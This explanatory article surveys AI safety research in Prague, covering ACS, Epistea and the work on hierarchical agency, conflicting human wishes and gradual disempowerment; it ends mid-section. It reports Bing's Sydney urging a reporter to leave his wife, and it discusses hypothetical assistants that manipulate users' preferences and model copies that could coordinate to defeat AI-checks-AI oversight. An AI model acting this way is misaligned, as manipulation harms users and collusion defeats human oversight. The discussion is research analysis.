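# AI safety research in Prague and Central Europe

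## Who works on AI safety in Prague and how they started

Prague has had a small cluster of organisations working on AI safety since 2022. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) does research at Charles University. Epistea organises events, handles money and paperwork for other projects, and opened a shared workplace called Fixed Point. Czech Priorities, a think tank that promotes evidence-based policy, has run a tournament in which people estimated the probability of future events, to find forecasters who could advise the Czech government in a crisis.

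Most of the research concerns alignment, the degree to which a system does what people want. The word usually refers to AI systems, which developers train on data instead of programming line by line. A system trained this way can do well in tests and still pursue something its makers did not intend. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gives a typical official definition. It describes alignment research as the search for ways to make and use AI so that it does what people intend, causes no harmful side effects and remains under human control. The word has a wider use in Prague, where the researchers at Charles University also study how far economies and states do what people want.

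### Two movements and one local group

The people who work on AI safety in Prague came from two overlapping movements, effective altruism and the rationality community. Effective altruists try to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. After comparing causes, many of them concluded that money and careers were best used to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. They considered advanced AI one of the main dangers, and many early AI safety groups grew out of the movement. The rationality community formed around the internet forum LessWrong and workshops on clear thinking, including those of the American Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Its members are interested in how people form and check their beliefs, which they call epistemics, and they have regularly discussed the dangers of AI on the forum since its early days.

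In the Czech Republic the two movements were almost one group. Members of the local LessWrong community set up the Czech Association for Effective Altruism in the second half of 2016, together with Radim Lacina from Oxford and Aleš Flídr from the effective altruism group at Harvard. Jan Kulveit, who later co-founded ACS, became an organiser. The association held meetups and lectures and ran several projects on AI safety and applied rationality. Its members also planned to look into founding a research institution for the most important problems of the long-term future.

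Kulveit came to the field from physics, in which he holds a doctorate from Charles University. He then became a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked on alignment and existential risk. During the covid pandemic, he co-founded Epidemic Forecasting and advised the World Health Organization and several governments, including the Czech one, according to *Jan Kulveit*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

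### A research group inside a university

Kulveit founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) after leaving Oxford, he told Daniel Filan in the May 2024 podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. His co-founder was Tomáš Gavenčiak, a theoretical computer scientist who had worked at Charles University, ETH Zurich and Google's Zurich office. They announced the group in 2022 in a post they wrote with Gavin Leech, one of their first collaborators. Another was Mihály Barasz, a former Google engineer who had earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The group started from the idea that a separate alignment problem arises at every boundary between systems with different goals, such as a company and a state or a developer and an AI, and that these problems affect one another.

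The group belongs to the Center for Theoretical Study, a small interdisciplinary institute at Charles University. A nonprofit also supports the group.

The founders wanted ACS to have both an academic and a nonprofit side. They wrote that academia has an amazing amount of brainpower, which people on LessWrong sometimes fail to appreciate, and they wanted easy access to it. They thought some academic incentives were dysfunctional but some academic norms were very good, and they expected their critics to help them keep to the good ones. They also thought the academic side would help with recruiting, because a young researcher who hopes for a university career gives up less by joining a university group than by working independently or at an unusual think tank, and because ACS could supervise master's and doctoral theses. The nonprofit side would give them more flexibility, access to resources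 and the means to pay people competitively.

The announcement did not name the nonprofit. Epistea later listed ACS among the projects it supports. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Epistea, z.s. ("z.s." marks a registered association under Czech law) as the recipient of the grant for ACS in the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on his giving.

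The Center is an unusual place for AI research. In April 2026 the Center for Theoretical Study's staff page, *People*, listed about forty names. Many are ecologists and philosophers, and the others include an archaeologist of the Neolithic, a scholar of ethnic conflict and the archivists who look after the papers of the Czech philosopher Jan Patočka. A few people work on subjects close to those of ACS. Roman Kotecký studies the mathematics of phase transitions, Jakub Steiner works on game theory, and Petr Tureček studies how culture evolves. None of these three is among the six contributors to the Center's research line on AI. Its page *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists them as Kulveit (the coordinator), Gavenčiak, Ada Böhm, Clem von Stengel, Nora Ammann and the economist Marek Hudík. Hudík, who works on decision theory and game theory, is the best candidate for the exchange between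 disciplines that the founders hoped for. But a list of contributors is poor evidence of who talks to whom, and the founders had asked for access to colleagues, not for joint papers.

ACS probably has a core of about half a dozen people, plus affiliates, though its current size is hard to determine. In 2024 Kulveit called it "a rather small group" and named four collaborators, the same people as on the Center's page except for Hudík. Of the six contributors, only Kulveit, Gavenčiak and Hudík were on the Center's staff list in April 2026. Some of the others may have contracts with the nonprofit, or only a loose affiliation. Ammann is loosely affiliated. She was a half-time research manager and researcher at ACS for a time, then moved most of her effort to PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a fellowship programme she had founded with two colleagues.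 She remained a research affiliate of ACS, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*. She and Kulveit both still listed ACS as an affiliation on the group's best-known paper, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how people could lose influence to AI step by step.

In October 2025, ACS Research's *ACS is hiring* advertised several full-time posts on gradual disempowerment, the "psychology" of language models (the systems behind chatbots) and machine learning experiments. Contracts ran for one or two years, at $80,000 to $300,000, and successful applicants could work in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The advertisement promised "a small team of polymaths" and a lot of travel, and discouraged anyone who wanted regular hours, a nice office and a manager to assign tasks. ACS was offering salaries in dollars and jobs on two continents,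 so the nonprofit half of the structure seems to be doing what the founders wanted. ACS is a Prague group by origin and university affiliation, but its newer members may live elsewhere.

### Epistea and Fixed Point

Epistea is older than ACS, but today's organisation has little in common with the original. Kulveit and a few collaborators founded it in 2019 to research and teach rationality. That summer they ran a workshop on group rationality, the Epistea Summer Experiment, and planned a series of workshops for 2020. The pandemic stopped those plans, and most of the staff moved on to other things.

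In 2022 Irena Kotíková was looking for a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives and administers grants for projects without a legal body of their own. She and Kulveit decided to revive Epistea as one, under her leadership. According to Epistea's *Announcing a new organization*, its staff manage payments and accounts for other projects, arrange travel and visas, and organise conferences, retreats and workshops. They offered these services worldwide, but noted that an association in the European Union suits projects based there.

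By 2023 Kotíková led four full-time staff and four contractors at Epistea. Jana Meixnerová headed programmes, Viktorie Havlíčková headed operations, and the rest of the team included a facilities manager and an interior designer. Epistea had more people than ACS listed a year later, but ACS was only one of its clients. The others included PIBBSS and the Human-Aligned AI Summer School, a short course on alignment. Epistea also ran its own programmes: a residency, which brings visiting researchers to one place for weeks or months, and the Prague Fall Season, a series of autumn events around the residency. It funded its work through project grants and overhead fees and had no long-term funder.

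The interior designer worked on Fixed Point, a five-floor coworking and event space beside Grébovka park in Prague. It offered up to 50 desks, a common room for 60 people, two large kitchens, a small gym, a nap room and a guesthouse with up to ten beds. Some 350 people visited during the 2022 Prague Fall Season. The name is a pun on the mathematical term for a value x that a function f leaves unchanged, so that f(x) = x. Theorems about fixed points appear in most of the subjects that people in the house work on. John Nash, for example, used one to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium.

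Epistea at first subsidised desks at its community space, a house in Prague. Its May 2023 post, *Announcing the Prague community space*, announced a move to paid membership at 880 euros a month, based on the monthly cost of running the house. Members got their own desk, 24-hour access and lunch, and students and people with irregular incomes could ask for a discount. The house was for people working on AI safety and other existential risks, on rationality, or in effective altruism more broadly. Epistea wanted to attract whole teams and event hosts as much as individuals. One researcher who had come for the 2022 season commented on the post that it was by far the best office they had been to, and also praised the cheap restaurants nearby.

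Of these organisations, ACS has the clearest evidence of activity in 2026. Kulveit and Gavenčiak were on the Center's staff list in April, and the 2026 staff page of PAIR, a camp that Kulveit used to direct, describes him as the group's current leader. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2026) scheduled its sixth edition in Prague for 13 to 16 July, with the alignment of complex systems among its topics. Epistea was still receiving grants for ACS in 2025, so the association is very likely still operating, at least as a fiscal sponsor. Epistea announced that its Fixed Point house would be open for the whole of 2023, but it was still looking for long-term funding at the time, so the announcement doesn't show whether the house is open in late 2026.

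### What people disagree about

The deepest disagreement is over what the alignment problem is. ACS's founders treat it as connected problems at many boundaries, and expect that a solution at one can fail because of what happens at another. A commenter on their 2022 announcement replied that the boundary between AI developers and a single AI is "hugely more difficult, hugely more lethal" than any other. Anyone who believes that will want nearly all the effort to go into that problem, and will see research on companies, states and markets as a diversion from technical work.

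The Prague organisations also differ in how they try to build a research field. Kulveit wanted ACS to give researchers jobs and let them take on large projects. PIBBSS started with fellowships, and most fellows go elsewhere afterwards. Epistea's staff focused on bringing many visitors together for a limited time, hoping that some would find collaborators or change careers. The organisations compete for the same grants and, in a city this size, for the same few organisers.

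The leading AI developers are American and Chinese, and a Czech ministry has little direct influence over them, so it is not obvious what a safety researcher should ask of a ministry or how to persuade it to listen. The commenter who objected to ACS's view of alignment was dismissive of politics in general, and thought that proposals to win over even the major governments ignored political feasibility. Czech Priorities, by contrast, assumes that officials will use good evidence and forecasts if someone supplies them. Kulveit's time as a pandemic adviser gives that assumption some support, although governments have a far more pressing reason to listen during an epidemic.

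To explain why this work happened in Prague, Epistea's staff credited the local community, which they said had long cared about running things well and creating places to work together. They added that the city suits EU citizens who want to settle on the continent. The staff were filling desks at the time, so they had a reason to promote the city. Kulveit's part in so many of the projects suggests that they owe more to him than to Prague. He helped to organise the effective altruism association, started the first Epistea, helped to rebuild it and co-founded ACS. He also directed the PAIR camp in 2023 and 2024, the second year alongside his early collaborator Barasz.

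## The Prague view that alignment involves many agents at once

ACS calls each boundary between systems with different goals an alignment interface. Such interfaces exist between a developer and its AI, a company and a state, a government and its citizens, and two states. Most alignment researchers study one interface and leave out the rest of the world. Typically, they try to align the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any mental work, with the people who build it, and assume that the AGI would then solve political problems.

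Dividing the work by interface is sensible if the problems at different interfaces are nearly independent, but the founders of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group thought there was a good chance that they interact strongly. One of their examples was a narrow AI that is very good at modelling and persuading people. If its engineers get it to do exactly what its owner asks, they solve the problem between the owner and the machine but worsen the problem between the owner and everyone else. Another example was a proposed standard for AI that does not lie. The founders didn't spell out the difficulty, but somebody would have to decide which statements count as lies, and companies and governments would all want a say.

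Such cases show that interfaces can interact. ACS's view depends on a stronger claim, that they interact enough to ruin a solution found at one of them. The founders had no measure of this and treated the claim as a bet. They named three topics that look important if it is right: agents made up of other agents, people whose own wishes conflict, and a world with many AI systems, none of them dominant.

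### Agents that consist of other agents

Kulveit calls a system an agent if it can be described briefly and usefully in terms of its goals and beliefs, a test he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" is short and informative, while a physical description of the cat would be enormously long. By this test, a company is often an agent, and so is each of its employees. A crowd in a shopping mall probably isn't, because it is easier to predict by looking at the people in it. ACS uses the term "hierarchical agency" for the relation between an agent and the smaller agents that make it up.

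Game theory is the mathematics of how agents on the same level interact, such as two firms or two states. It gives exact meanings to words like cooperation, threat and defection. ACS's founders knew of no comparable theory for the relation between a whole and its parts. They considered this gap one of the critical bottlenecks for alignment and set out to find such a theory, a kind of vertical game theory.

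Kulveit described what the theory would need in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a lightly edited conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. His first requirement is that the whole and its parts are the same type of mathematical object, so that the theory can be applied again one level up. Theories of voting don't meet this requirement because they combine voters into a decision or a contract, which can't itself be a voter at the next level. The objects must also have something like beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels. For example, a corporation may want its employees to be more loyal. Finally, the theory must be able to describe conflicts between levels, or a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts.

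Kulveit uses cults as an example of what current mathematics misses. Cult members approve of what they are doing, and their preferences match the cult's almost perfectly, so a model based on preferences shows no problem. Yet the members seem to have lost some of their agency to the group. In a family that works well, by contrast, belonging makes the members more capable. Kulveit wants a theory that can express this difference and give an exact meaning to a phrase like "the whole is kind to its parts". The opposite failure occurs when the parts take so much agency that the whole falls apart. He agreed with Filan that cancer is an example, because one part breaks the contract with the rest of the body.

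Some existing theories come close. In models of markets, traders and the market influence each other. But traders in these models interact only by buying and selling, and Kulveit pointed out that even a few deals outside the market change how it behaves. Traders with little computing power also tend to lose out. Cartesian frames, a formalism by Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), can divide an agent from its environment in many ways, but the objects in it have no goals.

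The gap may be narrower than the founders believed. One commenter on their announcement replied that organisational economists already have a great deal of game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors. The founders had conceded in a footnote that sociology, economics and evolutionary biology offer partial answers. But standard economic models of employment treat the employer and the worker as two separate players who sign a contract, not the worker as part of the employer, so they describe a horizontal relation between unequal parties. These models would help with many practical questions about companies and AI, but probably not with the cult.

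Another reader asked if all that matters is whether the agents at the top are aligned. Kulveit answered that "up" has nothing to do with power, since a university's Tea Appreciation Society is a whole made up of students but is much weaker than any of them.

### What active inference offers

Kulveit thinks the most promising starting point is active inference, a neuroscience theory associated mainly with Karl Friston. It builds on a newer account of perception, in which the brain constantly predicts sensory input and only the prediction error travels inward. In the older account, signals from the eyes travel into the brain and become more abstract on the way. Active inference extends the newer account to action. Suppose a person predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but their hand is empty. The brain can remove the error by giving up the prediction or by moving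 the hand to the cup, and the theory describes both with the same equations.

A brain that only reduced its prediction errors would look for a dull, predictable place and stay there. The theory therefore includes predictions that the brain cannot revise, which its proponents call fixed priors. For example, evolution has fixed the prediction of normal body temperature. A cold person can't revise that prediction to match how cold they are, so they have to warm up. Over the years they learn that people wear jackets in cold weather, and this belief comes to work like a goal. They expect to have a jacket on outside, so they pick one up at the door.

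A preference can take the form of a probability. Suppose the fixed prediction gives having tea a probability of 0.9 and not having it 0.1. The person will have tea with probability 0.8 if they get up and 0.1 if they stay seated. One common measure of the gap between two such distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of q × ln(q/g), where q is an outcome's probability given the action and g is its probability in the fixed prediction. The gap is about 0.04 for getting up and about 1.76 for staying seated, so the person gets up.

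Filan doubted that perception and action are so alike, because people should revise beliefs that don't match the world but change the world to match their desires. A person who wants tea shouldn't be satisfied by looking at a picture of a cup. Kulveit answered that the brain takes as given a future state in which the cup is in the hand, and works out which muscle positions would most likely go with it. That explains how a movement could follow from a prediction, but the fixed priors have to explain why some predictions give way to evidence and others don't. Kulveit also said that neuroscientists broadly accept the claim about perception but dispute the one about action. The mathematics reminded him of quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists did not yet know which formulations were equivalent. He was unsure about Friston's attempts to extend the theory to all living things.

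The theory is attractive for modelling hierarchical agency because everything in it is roughly a belief. A corporation and an employee could then be the same type of object, with different beliefs about the world and each other. The corporation's wish for loyalty would be a prediction that its employees are loyal, which it acts to make true. Influence also runs both ways between the layers of such a model, as many neuroscientists think it does in the brain.

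### How far the mathematics has got

ACS researchers have contributed to one partial result. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper with Kulveit among its eight authors, models agents that reduce the gap between what they believe will happen and what they prefer, much as in the tea example. The agents can be more or less rational and can have false beliefs about the world. The paper defines a new equilibrium as a set of strategies in which every agent minimises its own expected free energy, the theory's name for this kind of gap. This extends game theory to more realistic players, but none of these players is made up of the others.

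Others have found the idea useful. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) applies it to power in society and notes that a group can settle into an equilibrium in which a handful of agents control the rest. The open questions are which equilibria are better for a society and how to change incentives so that people reach them.

A group of active inference agents is not necessarily an active inference agent itself. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025) studied games in which each player minimised expected free energy, and found that the group as a whole did not necessarily minimise it. The result resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off. The theory therefore does not automatically work at every scale, and a theory of wholes and parts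 needs an extra account of when the parts add up to an agent.

*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) approaches the problem through coalitions. Each possible coalition C has a value v(C), and the free energy of the whole system is lowest when the probability of each coalition is proportional to exp(βv(C)). β sets how sharply the system favours valuable coalitions. If one coalition has value 2 and another has value 1, the first is about 2.7 times as likely at β = 1 and about 20 times as likely at β = 3. The paper also isolates the effects that appear only when several agents act together. The mathematics therefore includes groups, but its top level is a probability distribution over coalitions. That distribution has no beliefs or goals of its own, so it seems to fail Kulveit's first requirement much as the contract does.

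The theory that ACS wanted in 2022 does not seem to exist yet. Kulveit called it a moonshot in 2024 and said he would not claim to have reached it, and in March 2025 he was still asking for a better theory of agency. *Aligning what?*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that only the equivalent of five to ten people work full-time on alignment above and below the level of the single AI. It lists Kulveit, Emmett Shear, several organisations and Richard Ngo, who has written on a scale-free theory of agency. With so few people working on it, the lack of a result is weak evidence that one is impossible. But ACS's larger claims for the theory, including the comparison with game theory, remain hopes.

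### People who want conflicting things

The second founding topic does not depend on a new theory. Alignment researchers who say that an AI should do what a person wants usually assume that this person, whom they call the principal, has one consistent set of wishes. *The self-unalignment problem* (2023), a post based mostly on Kulveit's ideas and written mostly by a co-author, gives a simple model of a principal whose wishes conflict. The principal H consists of parts p1 to pn with different goals, a shared model of the world, and an aggregation rule Σ that turns the parts' wishes into actions. H may be a person, a household or a company. The argument only requires conflicting wishes, so the parts need not be agents themselves. This helps answer Filan's doubt about whether human minds really consist of sub-agents.

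For example, a woman might have to choose whether to accept a job abroad (A), keep her present job near her parents (B), or go back to university in the next city (C). One part of her cares about money, one about family and one about learning, and Σ is a majority vote.

| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1, money | A | B | C |
| p2, family | B | C | A |
| p3, learning | C | A | B |

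Two parts prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that this can happen with majority voting.

Now she asks an AI assistant to arrange whatever she wants. It might follow Σ and ask her to choose between two options at a time. If it starts with A and B, she picks A, then prefers C to A, and ends up with C. If it starts with B and C, she ends up with A, and if it starts with C and A, she ends up with B. The option the assistant keeps for last always wins, so the assistant has made the decision for her even though it followed every answer she gave.

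If the assistant looks at the parts instead, it won't find an option that every part would be willing to switch to, because each option is some part's favourite. Every switch leaves at least one part worse off, so all three options are what economists call Pareto-optimal. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second produces a tie, with three points for each option. If the assistant counts p1's points as worth a tenth more than the others', A wins with 3.2, against 3.1 for B and 3 for C, but her wishes give it no basis for using that weight or any other.

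Other voting rules would avoid the circle, but somebody has to choose the rule. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule based only on rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. "Do what the principal wants" therefore has several meanings, and the principal's life could go differently depending on which one is followed.

The example also shows why an AI might have an incentive to make its user more consistent. Whichever option the assistant arranges, two of the woman's three parts would prefer a different one. If its developers trained it to win approval, it can improve its score by changing her preferences instead of her options. If it persuades p3 to swap its first two choices, A beats both B and C, and a stable majority of her parts is content. An equally small change to p1 would make B the winner, and one to p2 would make C the winner, so whoever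 chooses which part to persuade also chooses her future. The founders of ACS expected that an AI that looked successfully aligned would often have such an incentive, and thought it dangerous to put people under this kind of pressure.

Kulveit gives more ordinary examples. A man asks his assistant to make him more productive at work. He would probably work more, at least for a while, if he stopped caring about friends, family, sport and art, so an assistant that follows the request may help him stop. An assistant that looks beyond the request to the person's parts can do just as badly. A woman asks for a holiday destination for herself and her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner dialogue, concludes that deep down she wants to leave him, and books somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up. A developer could also have the AI learn everything about the person, including the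 parts and the rule, and then make it more intelligent. But some values are harder to compute than others, and nobody knows which would grow and which would shrink.

Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, has proved a theorem about parts that disagree over facts as well as goals. If an AI serves two such parties efficiently, over time it must give more weight to the one whose beliefs better predict its observations, because the two are willing to bet. If one expects rain and the other sun, both will gladly agree that whoever is right decides what happens next. Kulveit liked that the theorem addresses the problem but found the result rather cruel, since a part can lose its values just because it was bad at forecasting. He was more favorable to coherent extrapolated volition, an old proposal by MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI does what people would want if they knew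 more and had thought for longer. He considered it a good list of wishes that nobody knows how to turn into a training objective.

Kulveit's real-life example is Sydney, the code name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In 2023 it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. Most people saw this as a failure of alignment. Kulveit agreed that it could be one, but noted that the reporter presumably wanted a great story and got one. Microsoft had apparently told the chatbot to be engaging, and it was. Parts of the company may have enjoyed the attention while others dreaded the press. If almost any behaviour counts as aligned with somebody's wishes under some reading, calling a system aligned is not very informative unless its developers state which reading they mean.

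This is probably the best argument in ACS's programme. It doesn't depend on a forecast of how many AIs there will be, and it applies even to one person using one chatbot. It is less clear how much harm the problem does. Human assistants also work for people with muddled wishes, and they mostly manage by asking questions and leaving big decisions to their employers. Kulveit's answer would be that a cleverer assistant finds more ways to influence which wishes prevail, and that we can't count on today's systems to keep their habits as they improve.

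### AI services with no ruler

The third topic draws heavily on Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI might arrive as many specialised services instead of one all-purpose agent. ACS's founders imagined an ecosystem of AI systems that differ in power and independence, in which no single system can take over. Researchers can then ask questions that make little sense for an isolated AI, such as whether competing systems evolve towards similar designs, as sharks and dolphins did, and whether habits that many systems share can begin to act like an agent, with goals that no one gave them. The founders called such patterns "molochs", a name common on LessWrong for competitive traps that everyone dislikes but nobody can leave.

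Small versions of these questions can be tested experimentally. Kulveit described a test in which AI assistants negotiate the sale of a car. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and obedient, but the buyer's assistant should be able to refuse when the seller's assistant says that the deal is amazing and the buyer must take it. ACS built a toolkit called InterLab for such experiments, which suit a small university group because they require access to the models but not the ability to train them. ACS members have since compared how language models treat other AIs with how they treat people.

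A person's safety in such a world depends on the balance between the systems, and on whether institutions made up of people and machines still need people. The second concern grew into the group's work on gradual disempowerment.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In a comment on ACS's announcement, Yudkowsky argued that one interface is far deadlier than all the others. He accepted that other interfaces have problems. For example, an employee might sell an AI lab's code to China, which could end in disaster. But he argued that the skills needed to prevent this have nothing in common with those needed to build an AGI that doesn't kill everyone, and he saw nobody with a reasonable plan for building one. He thought that people who understand the technical problem had mostly gone quiet because they didn't know what to say. Those who were still eager didn't understand it, so they worked on easier problems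 and drew neat diagrams connecting them to the hard one. The announcement seemed to him to be an example of this.

Kulveit replied that they had a deeper disagreement. He said that Yudkowsky thinks in sharp boundaries, with a system either too weak to help with alignment or strong enough to kill us. Kulveit expects mostly continuous change, with time to notice trouble and slow down. If he is right, the world will become strange before it becomes extremely strange, and politics will look very different by the time AGI arrives. In that case, the most powerful AI will still be weaker than the rest of the world together, which will resist a takeover. He therefore thought it implausible, and dangerous, to plan for one team to build an aligned AGI and use it to settle politics. He would rather find ways to keep an ecosystem of AIs in balance, and hoped that mathematics would help, as he believed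 the theory of mutually assured destruction had helped to prevent nuclear war.

He also told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's writing was far from quiet, and that following him too closely was doing people more harm than good. But he conceded that he would be much more pessimistic about his own work if he shared the discrete view.

Other readers, including one who had reacted much as Yudkowsky did, doubted that the disagreement was mainly about continuity. Another pointed out that Kulveit had combined several claims, including that progress will be slow and that an AI can be useful for alignment research before it is dangerous, and that someone could accept one and reject another. Kulveit said he had skipped several steps on purpose and listed some of them as questions. If AI systems inside the labs do much of the alignment work, and everybody knows it, won't governments and the public try to influence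 how it is done? Does it matter to the technical problem whether 300 or 30,000 people work on it?

Kulveit's reply makes a fair case that politics will matter, but it doesn't answer the stronger half of the objection. Even if change is gradual and governments get deeply involved, someone still has to make the AI safe, and perhaps nothing learned about states and companies helps with that. The problem of conflicting wishes is a better answer to Yudkowsky, since it arises inside the interface he cares about most. He could respond that any reading of what people want would do for a start, as long as everyone survives. The post on self-unalignment criticizes this approach, which sets aside the nature of the principal and looks for methods that would work for an AI of any strength. Kulveit objects that weaker systems come first, and that they already have to deal with people who have conflicting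 wishes.

### The character of language models

ACS's founders wrote about AI in general, but within two years much of the group's work concerned language models. The "psychology" in ACS Research's 2025 job advertisement covered how these models see themselves, how they behave in groups and how ideologies spread among them. Another advertised post combined such questions with agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is. The work on language models grew partly out of active inference. *Predictive Minds*, a December 2023 paper by Kulveit and his co-authors, compares language models with brains. Both predict their inputs, but a person who moves a hand sees the result at once, while a model's words reach the internet and influence later training slowly, if at all. The paper considers what would happen if this feedback loop became tighter.

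Kulveit's *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (2024) describes a chatbot as having three layers. The surface layer produces quick, generic reactions. The second layer is a character, a fairly stable personality that persists mainly because answers that don't fit it are improbable. The deepest layer, which he calls the predictive ground, is the general ability to predict text that the model learned from its training data. A user who writes that life seems pointless may first get a stock reply about seeking help. If the user then describes existential despair and asks for a philosophical view, the answers come from the character layer and become more thoughtful. Kulveit bases the model largely on his own experience with chatbots, so it is better read as a set of hypotheses than as a finding.

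In early 2026 Anthropic published a similar account, the persona selection model. In this view a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training data, and later training refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. The two accounts are not really independent, because alignment researchers had described language models as simulators of characters before either appeared. Kulveit told Filan in 2024 that much of that earlier work had reinvented ideas from active inference under new names.

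In *The Pando Problem* (March 2025), Kulveit asked what counts as one AI. Pando is a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that share a single root system. The grove can be called one organism or many, depending on what we want to know. A chatbot is at least as hard to count. "The AI" may mean a single conversation, the trained network behind millions of conversations, a family of models that keeps its name through updates, or a character. One network can support several characters, and a developer could probably recreate a character fairly well by training a different network on enough of the character's conversations.

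The answer affects safety plans in which one AI checks another, because these plans treat the AIs as separate players with separate interests. Kulveit suggested that readers hold a toothpick in each hand and make the hands fence. It is easy to stage a fight but hard to have a real one, because each hand's player knows too much about the other. Two copies of a model may be in a similar position. If each expects the other to behave as it does, they can act together without exchanging messages, and a game theorist who counted them as two players would predict the wrong result. Kulveit offered this as an intuition and thought that experiments could already test parts of it.

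The essay also complicates ACS's own third topic. The ecosystem of 2022 was safe from a takeover because no single agent was strong enough. But if thousands of AI services run on a few similar models that coordinate because they are alike, a world that seems to have many agents may have only a few. Kulveit advised researchers to check whether their conclusions survive different ways of counting AIs.

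## The argument that people could lose influence gradually

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever escaped its makers and seized power, as happens in most accounts of AI catastrophe. Companies, voters and governments could instead hand over work and decisions to AI one step at a time, usually for sensible reasons, until institutions no longer depend on people. They call this gradual disempowerment. In ACS's terms, people could lose influence at their interfaces with companies and states even if developers solved the problem at the interface between themselves and their AI.

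Of the six authors, only Kulveit had his sole affiliation in Prague. Ammann's first affiliation was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds ambitious research. The other four worked elsewhere: Raymond Douglas at Telic Research, Deger Turan at the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus, David Krueger at the University of Montreal and its AI institute Mila, and David Duvenaud at the University of Toronto. Even so, 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, credits ACS with leading the work.

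An eleven-page version appeared in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, under the blunter title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. ICML uses the label "position" for papers that argue for a view. This one contains no experiments, so it relies on reasoning and historical comparisons.

Other writers had similar worries. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour makes people less important to production than factories and data centres, so society has less reason to care about people. A version of the essay became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, a series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has described how many smaller harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe. Such scenarios have been criticised,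 for example in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines Kasirzadeh's account together with the Prague one.

### Six claims

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and states, serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep these systems in line. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on human labour and thought.
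3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If several of them drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps for good. In the extreme case they could not even keep themselves alive.

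The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and his co-authors use "explicit alignment" for deliberate steering and "implicit alignment" for the effect of needing people. A government that lives on taxes from a skilled workforce has a reason to build schools and hospitals whether or not anyone votes for them. Implicit alignment also supports explicit alignment. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works because the customers have wages to spend. An election binds a government partly because officials and soldiers might refuse to serve one that ignored the result. If this is right, voting could lose most of what makes it effective even if a country kept all its voting laws.

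Someone who thinks that institutions serve people mainly because of laws, elections and ordinary decency can accept that AI will replace most jobs and still reject the conclusion that people would gradually lose influence. On this view, mass unemployment would be a serious economic problem, but voters could solve it through the state. The disagreement is hard to settle with evidence, because no large society has ever managed without human labour.

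The fourth claim doesn't depend on the second. A media company that earns money from attention already has a reason to make its app hard to stop using. Better AI would give it more ways to do that, even in a country where everyone still had a job.

### The economy

Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. These figures overlap, since workers spend most of their wages, and they help explain why the economy mostly produces things that people want. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and to earn the money workers spend, they have to offer food, housing and holidays that people like. Workers also have some influence because they can refuse jobs, so an employer whose business disgusts people has to pay more to staff it.

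AI could break this circuit by taking away people's wages. A firm that replaces its accountants with cheaper AI can undercut its competitors, which must then do the same or lose customers, even if none of them wants the overall result. AI labour also expands much faster than human labour, because a company can copy a trained system in minutes, while it takes some twenty years to raise and educate an accountant. Once students, employers and governments expect AI to do the accounting, they will spend less on training people for it, so human accountants will fall behind even sooner.

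*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real users interact with AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. For example, an accountant who works alone would first lose her clients to an accountant with a good AI assistant, and the second accountant would later lose them to the assistant.

As wages shrink relative to the rest of the economy, firms earn more by selling to whoever has the rest of the money, which could be other firms, governments, the owners of capital or even AI systems. Kulveit discussed the last possibility in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (February 2026). If AI systems own capital and spend it on their own goals, their spending probably counts as consumption too. The economy can then grow by serving them, and no one could tell from the growth figures that people were no longer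 the customers. Economists usually assume instead that profits end up with people, who spend them on things they enjoy.

### Culture

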